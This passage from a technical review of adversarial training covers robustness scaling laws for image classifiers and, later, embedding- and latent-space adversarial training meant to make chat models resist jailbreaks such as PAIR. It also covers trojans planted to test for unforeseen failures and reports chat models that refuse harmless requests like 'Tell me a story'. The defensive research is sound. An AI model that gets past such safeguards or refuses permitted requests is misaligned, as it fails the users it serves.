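| 1 | 3,072 | 526 | 3,879 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 229 | 1,755 |

With one training example, the average clean margin is almost six standard deviations above zero, so errors are extremely rare without an attack. But the attacker can subtract more than this average margin and succeeds on about 94% of test points. With ten examples, the average margin under attack is 1,317, which is also almost six standard deviations above zero.

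Keeping the attacker's gain from noise small requires $n$ to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, where one example is still enough for ordinary learning. They prove that robust learning then needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, whatever the learning algorithm. This lower bound also assumes a class centre drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution.

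Photographs don't fit this model, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the classes aren't round clouds. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second model, in which every input is +1 or −1, with some signs flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding undoes the attack. A suitable architecture can therefore remove the need for more data in the second model but not in the first.

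### Generated images

The extra photographs used in 2020 were 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. An ordinary classifier supplied their labels. Later work mostly used images from generative models, which learn from CIFAR10's 50,000 training images and can then produce any number of new ones.

Generated images help even though they contain no new observations of the world. They fill in plausible examples between the real images, so the classifier is trained against attacks at many more points. Without them, a large network trains on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, which encourages robust overfitting.

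The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the means and covariances of the features that a trained network extracts from real and generated images. An FID of 0 means these statistics match exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven sets of generated images with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. Most of the sets came from the same generator, which produced better images when it took more steps.

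RobustBench counts only additional real images as extra data. It therefore marks its top CIFAR10 entry as using no extra data, although training used 300 million generated images.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size, data and image quality together. They trained eight wide residual networks on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, with each network seeing almost every image only once. Training used ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked CIFAR10 test images:

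$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

$$B = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of a given quality. Worse images raise $E$ and reduce $B$, so adding more of them removes less of the loss. The fit also predicted the results for two held-out sets of generated images.

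A second fit converts the loss $L$ into accuracy, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. We can use both fits to break down the predicted loss of the team's best network, WRN-94-16, which has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The calculation assumes an FID of 1.65, the best score among the team's generators.

| Part of the predicted loss | Loss | Accuracy gained by removing it |
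|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 | 5.6 points |
| Imperfect image quality | 0.081 | 6.1 points |
| Remainder | 0.480 | – |

The total of 0.695 corresponds to an accuracy of 73.7%, and the network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The agreement is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

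By this formula, ten times as many weights would add 1.9 points, and ten times as many images would add 2.3. Network size helps, but it accounts for less of the remaining loss than either the number or the quality of the images.

### Dividing the compute

A researcher with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more images. Adversarial training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6\,ND$ for ordinary training of a language model. A factor of nine comes from the adversarial method, because each update takes as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes instead of three. Most of the remaining difference arises because convolution uses each weight repeatedly.

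Minimizing the fitted loss for a given cost gives

$$N \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.52}$$

where $C$ is the amount of compute. With 100 times as much compute, the best choice is a network about nine times larger and about 11 times as many images. The balance changes when the generated images are poor. For the worst set, a simpler fit put most of the extra compute into the network.

These estimates suggested that the previous record holder, WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights, on more images with the same amount of compute. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for WRN-70-16, and it needs less than a third of the arithmetic to classify an image.

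### The predicted ceiling

Even with perfect images, an infinitely large network and unlimited training, the formula predicts a loss of 0.48, or an accuracy of about 90%. With the best images available to the team, the limit is about 84%. Getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 700 million times as many as the record network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

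The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. It comes from extrapolating far beyond the compute used in any experiment and to better images than any the team had. Another formula, which fitted all seven sets of images, gives a remaining loss of 0.52, or 87% accuracy by the same conversion. Both formulas describe one family of networks trained with one recipe, so a better architecture or training method could raise the limit.

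The team compared the ceiling with their human study. The three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would also be right on every image the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The two figures are close, but this may be a coincidence. An attacker had altered the images to fool this network, not the people, and attacking a more robust network would produce different images. The 727 invalid images are a stronger reason to expect some ceiling on accuracy. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded them, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

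They also found that training can produce such images. In one example, the ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog while the label remained "horse". Minimizing the loss on that image teaches the network something wrong, and neither a larger network nor a stronger attack would fix this.

### The universal law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke give a theoretical reason why size might be necessary. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each. If it fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

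$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on how much of the noise the network has fitted. About $n$ weights can be enough to memorize $n$ labels, but memorizing them with a smooth function takes about $nd$. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that no function of the input can predict.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on most inputs. Gaussian distributions in many dimensions have this property.
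- The weights aren't astronomically large, and small changes to them cause limited changes in the output.

The proof compares the number of different functions a network can express with the chance that any one of them fits the noise. For inputs of typical length 1, a function with Lipschitz constant $\ell$ varies by only about $\ell/\sqrt{d}$, so the chance that one such function matches the noise on $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/\ell^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can express roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/\ell^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

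For CIFAR10, $nd$ is about 154 million, which is between the sizes of WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. The law leaves out constants, so this doesn't make 154 million a meaningful threshold. It also isn't clear that $d$ should be the number of pixel values, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. For MNIST, $nd$ is 47 million, but the robust network from 2017 had only about 3 million weights. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a smaller effective dimension could explain such differences.

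The law applies only to networks that fit noise in their training labels. It is therefore compatible with the finding that more generated images made networks more robust in practice, even though the bound for a given network rises by a factor of about 32 with 1,000 times as many images. A network that sees 50 million images a few times each has less opportunity to memorize them.

For adversarial training, the law therefore means that a small network can't both memorize noisy labels and be smooth everywhere, though it can still be robust if it doesn't memorize the noise. A large network can still be fragile, because the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and doesn't guarantee that training finds a smooth function. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any real image, whereas the robust loss depends only on the network's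 behavior inside the ε-balls.

### ImageNet with a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues increased network size and data much further on ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained vision transformers with up to about a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training with small images and weak attacks, then trained briefly with full-sized images and stronger attacks. The images have no class labels, so the networks learned to match each image to its caption.

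Their largest network improved on the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ attacks, to about 71% at ε = 4/255. It also gained 14.2 points for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1. These gains are far larger than any from redesigning a network of fixed size. But the network, the data and the source of the labels all changed together, so the record doesn't show how much of the gain came from capacity.

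*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded about 13.4% less often with ten times as many weights and about 3.2% less often with ten times as much data. The study measured robustness to black-box perturbations instead of PGD or AutoAttack, so this does not necessarily contradict the CIFAR10 scaling law, where data mattered slightly more. It also found that some networks trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections.

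### The leaderboards in 2026

Progress on the standard leaderboards has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. The most robust ImageNet network in the survey had 62.12% accuracy, so the leaderboard doesn't include the web-scale network with about 71%.

On CIFAR10, which network ranks first depends on the attack. *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, adds an operation after the activation functions of an adversarially trained network to remove small variations around each feature's mean. This raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and Bunzel ranks the resulting network first on that basis.

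RobustBench ranks the *MeanSparse* model second because a version of Auto-PGD adapted to this operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, which erased the apparent gain on CIFAR-10. The adapted attack uses Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients. *MeanSparse* also reports records of 44.78% on CIFAR-100, up from 42.67%, and 62.12% on ImageNet, up from 59.56%. Those gains are uncertain unless they also hold under an adapted attack.

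Scale has also improved clean accuracy on CIFAR10, which is 93.68% for the leading WRN-94-16. Bunzel reports 95.34% for WRN-40-8, a smaller wide residual network with ordinary training, so adversarial training may now lower clean accuracy by only about two points. The proper comparison would be with an ordinarily trained WRN-94-16, but nobody has published its accuracy.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on harder data sets. Bunzel finds an average drop of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, counting only networks whose architecture also has a published result with ordinary training. A broader CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points is less reliable, because it appears to compare some networks with the 95.34% figure from CIFAR-10.

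## From 2016 to 2026: perturbing the embeddings and activations of language models

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on images but has often raised it on text classification. The early work on text wasn't meant as a defence, because its perturbations don't correspond to anything an attacker could type. Since 2024, researchers have used similar perturbations to make chat models more resistant to attacks that use real text.

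### From tokens to vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's value can change slightly, from 100 to 101, but a token can only be replaced by another token. The simplest numerical code for a token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these vectors are the same distance apart, so a ball around the vector for "good" contains either no other token or the whole vocabulary, including "bad".

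An attacker can search over token replacements instead, but the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of tokens replaced. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 1.5 million ways to replace one token and 1.1 trillion ways to replace two.

The usual substitute is to perturb the network's embeddings. The first layer of a language model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and this vector can change by any amount. With $E_\theta(x)$ for the embeddings of text $x$ and $f_\theta$ for the rest of the network, the objective becomes

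$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i} L\big(f_\theta(E_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of the $i$th token's embedding. Some methods give each token its own budget, as in this formula, and others set one budget for the whole text. PGD and the weight update work as they do for images.

### Text classifiers

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced this approach in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They moved a text's word embeddings a single step along the loss gradient, with an ℓ2 length of ε over the whole text, and added the loss at the perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and stated that the method wasn't a defence, since a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding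 layer.

On IMDB film reviews, the method reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations reduced it only to 7.20%. A variant that penalizes changes in the network's own prediction doesn't need labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and it reduced the error rate to 5.91%. On a smaller set of short reviews, the same variant raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

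Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied multi-step attacks to larger networks in *FreeLB*. Their attack takes two or three steps, again with a single budget for the whole text. On eight language tasks, the best ε ranged from 0.15 to 0.6. Each attack step also produces a weight gradient, as in free training, but *FreeLB* averages these gradients and updates the weights once, after the attack. An update therefore takes two or three passes instead of one. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa.

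These networks use dropout during training, so each attack step would normally target a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same units switched off throughout an attack. On one task this raised median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%, though repeated runs varied by more than a point.

### How the network sets the size of ε

The image format fixes the scale of pixel values, but training sets the scale of embeddings. For example, if each embedding is a single number, 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and the next layer multiplies it by 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the score of "good" from 1 to 0.5. If both embeddings are then multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weight is divided by 10, both words keep their scores, but the same attacker can lower the score of "good" only to 0.95.

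The network has become more robust by this measure without changing its output on any text. If training can enlarge the embeddings without limit, it can bring the loss under attack arbitrarily close to the clean loss. The best attainable robust loss, $V$, then equals the best attainable clean loss, so a low value is not evidence of robustness.

Miyato and colleagues saw this problem and prevented it by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. A rescaled embedding with 256 entries typically has a norm of 16, and all the embeddings in an average-length review together have a norm of about 247. One budget that worked well, ε = 5, is about 2% of that. *FreeLB* doesn't rescale the embeddings. It starts with networks that already have learned embeddings, and brief further training may not change their scale much, but nothing in the objective prevents a larger change.

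The same ε can allow a much stronger attack on one network than on another, partly because their embeddings can differ in scale. Expressing ε as a fraction of the average embedding length corrects for scale, but the distance between neighbouring tokens still depends on the vocabulary and the number of embedding dimensions. If ε limits the perturbation of each token separately, a vocabulary that splits the same sentence into more tokens also allows the attacker a larger total perturbation.

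### Embedding attacks on chat models

Adversarial training tries to make chat models refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has altered the request. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) searches for altered text and trains the model on it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the text search with PGD on the embeddings, which reduced the forward and backward passes needed for one adversarial example from 2,570 to 20. Their complete training runs needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still works with embeddings because of the computation needed to search for text attacks.

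The attack takes ten steps and has a separate ℓ2 budget, ε, for each token. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average embedding size, at 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. They trained small matrices added to the linear layers, which presumably kept the embeddings fixed so that the network could not enlarge them.

Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first method, CAT, then minimizes

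$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first two terms make the safe answer more likely under attack and the harmful one less likely. The third uses ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ to keep the model useful. Without it, a model could reach a low loss by refusing every request. The second term has no lower bound, so the method limits how far training can reduce it. As with BETA, the game isn't zero-sum, so Danskin's theorem doesn't directly apply to the update.

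The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares how strongly the trained model prefers the safe answer under attack with how strongly the original model preferred it without an attack. Calling the increase in the log odds $h$, it minimizes

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target is an increase of 2, which multiplies the odds of the safe answer by about 7.4. The loss rises again beyond the target, so training does not keep pushing the model further from the original.

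Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with three automated text attacks. One of them, PAIR, succeeded on 40% of requests against Zephyr trained with R2D2 and on 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

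Usefulness fell slightly on standard benchmarks, but these may understate the damage. The benchmarks usually leave out the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well. With the template, the R2D2 model refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training were also short commands. Models trained with CAT and CAPO also refused harmless requests, but much less often.

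One-step CAPO was about as robust as the ten-step version but slightly less useful. One-step training on images often ends in catastrophic overfitting, so this result needs testing on more models before anyone relies on it.

### Perturbing the activations

Embeddings are only the first of many internal vectors. Latent adversarial training perturbs a later layer's output, or activations. If $f$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and $g$ is the rest, the objective for $N$ examples is

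$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because later layers represent more abstract features, so a perturbation there may trigger a failure even if nobody has found an input that causes it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out that some perturbed activations can't come from any real input. They clip each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch to keep it out of irrelevant regions.

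The meaning of ε is also less clear for activations. If one unit's output is typically about 0.1 and another's is about 10, a change of 0.5 is large for the first and small for the second. Casper and colleagues tried measuring perturbations relative to each unit's usual variation, but found no clear difference in results. Earlier layers can also enlarge the activations, much as a network can enlarge its embeddings.

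They used PGD at several values of ε to perturb the output of the last residual block in ResNet-50 and layer 3 of DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 24 layers. To test for failures absent from training, they planted trojans, which are wrong responses that a particular trigger sets off. They then measured the tradeoff between clean performance and robustness.

On ImageNet, latent training improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than input-space training, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features, the difference was only 1.5%. For the text classifier, latent training did about 1% better than embedding training on both kinds of failure. The comparison somewhat favours latent training, because the team chose a layer that gave good results, while input-space training involves no choice of layer. In some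 configurations, both methods made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made this a targeted method for chat models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their attack searches for activations that produce a particular harmful answer. For Llama2-7B, it perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, but only at the tokens of the request. Each layer has its own ℓ2 budget, which the team chose by trying different values. The outer loss again favours the safe answer over the harmful one. To preserve usefulness, the team also trains the model on ordinary conversations or penalises it for departing from the original model.

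The table shows their results for Llama3-8B. The last column combines embedding and latent attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the latent ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
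| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of the best of six attacks | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |

Compared with refusal training alone, adding the attacks to training halved the success rate of the best attack, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as many passes. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their automatic grader counted some failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. But they also found prompts by hand that defeated the trained model, so the figures don't cover every attack.

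On Llama2-7B, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The pass count exaggerates the practical saving because it doesn't include how many passes can run in parallel.

### Real text outside the ball

Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker that perturbs embeddings as strictly stronger than one limited to text, because it can make changes that no text can produce. This is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations also contains every change that the text attacker can make. The highest loss in the ball is then an upper bound on the loss under any allowed text attack. Otherwise, a text attack outside the ball could cause a higher loss, even when PGD finds the exact maximum inside it.

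The balls in these experiments are probably too small to contain word substitutions. If two embeddings have the same length, their distance as a fraction of that length is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. In the model Miyato and colleagues trained, the nearest neighbour of "great" had $1-c$ = 0.159. For embeddings of typical length, the two words are about 9 apart, but the budget for the entire review was 5. With the ε of 0.05 used for Llama2-7B, a replacement token of the same length would need a cosine above 0.9987 with the original to be inside the ball. Perturbing the existing embeddings also cannot represent attacks that add tokens, because those attacks change the length of the text.

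Embedding training can still improve robustness to text attacks if its effects extend beyond the ball, but experiments on this have given conflicting results. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* attacked film-review classifiers with real text. The first two attacks in the table substitute words, and the third changes characters.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
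|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.24% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 26.05% |
| *FreeLB* | 88.74% | 19.51% | 24.55% | 24.52% |
| Mixtures of synonyms (ASCC) | 87.77% | 15.13% | 23.50% | 26.80% |
| Added DeepWordBug examples | 87.12% | 22.36% | 26.11% | 37.43% |

PGD on embeddings gained two to six points, so most attacks still succeeded. ASCC replaces the ball with the set of weighted averages of the embeddings of a word's synonyms. This set grows and shrinks with the embeddings, which removes the problem of scale, and it includes the synonyms' own embeddings. But in this test ASCC did no better overall than PGD, and against TextFooler it did worse than ordinary training.

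The chat-model results are more encouraging. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but without attacks, its robustness to text attacks didn't improve, so the embedding attacks were responsible for the gain. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. The p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so this is weak evidence that embedding attacks can substitute for text attacks when measuring robustness.

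The two sets of results may differ because the tasks differ. A chat model has to learn one response, refusal, to a recognizable kind of request, whereas a review classifier has to choose between two opposite answers, and a few words can determine which is correct. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

### A penalty instead of a ball

In *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the hard limit on the perturbation and charge the attacker for its size. They train language models on

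$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(E_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \rho\,\|\delta\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $y$ is the next token at each position and ρ = 1.3. The norm covers the whole text. If the loss is nearly linear with gradient $a$, the best perturbation is $a/(2\rho)$. It raises the loss by $\|a\|_2^2/(2\rho)$, and the penalty cancels half of that gain. The attacker therefore makes larger changes to texts on which the network is more sensitive, while an attacker with a ball would move a distance of ε on every text.

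A penalty can also make the inner problem easier. If the second derivative of the loss is at most $c$ in every direction, subtracting the penalty lowers that bound to $c - 2\rho$. When $\rho$ is greater than $c/2$, the inner objective is strongly concave and has only one maximum. Many convergence theorems have to assume strong concavity, but here the trainer can create it by choosing a large enough $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.3$, the second derivative of the loss has to stay below 2.6 in every direction, which is hard to guarantee for a large transformer.

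The penalty makes the problem of scale worse. Multiplying the embeddings by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the gradient ten times smaller. In the linear approximation, this makes the gain ten times smaller for an attacker confined to a ball, but a hundred times smaller for one subject to a penalty. The embeddings in this objective depend on the weights being trained, so training can easily reduce the loss by enlarging the embeddings.

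Zhai and colleagues take one attack step and one weight step at a time, and adjust each update to have about the same size in every direction. They prove convergence under strong concavity and other conditions. In their largest language experiment, they trained OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion weights, on web text. After 4,200 seconds, the training loss was 5.88 with their best method and 6.13 with Muon, an existing optimizer that uses similar updates. A loss of 5.88 is equivalent to choosing among about 360 equally likely tokens, so the model was still early in training. The language experiments compare losses under the same kind of objective, so they are evidence of faster optimization but not of robustness to altered text.
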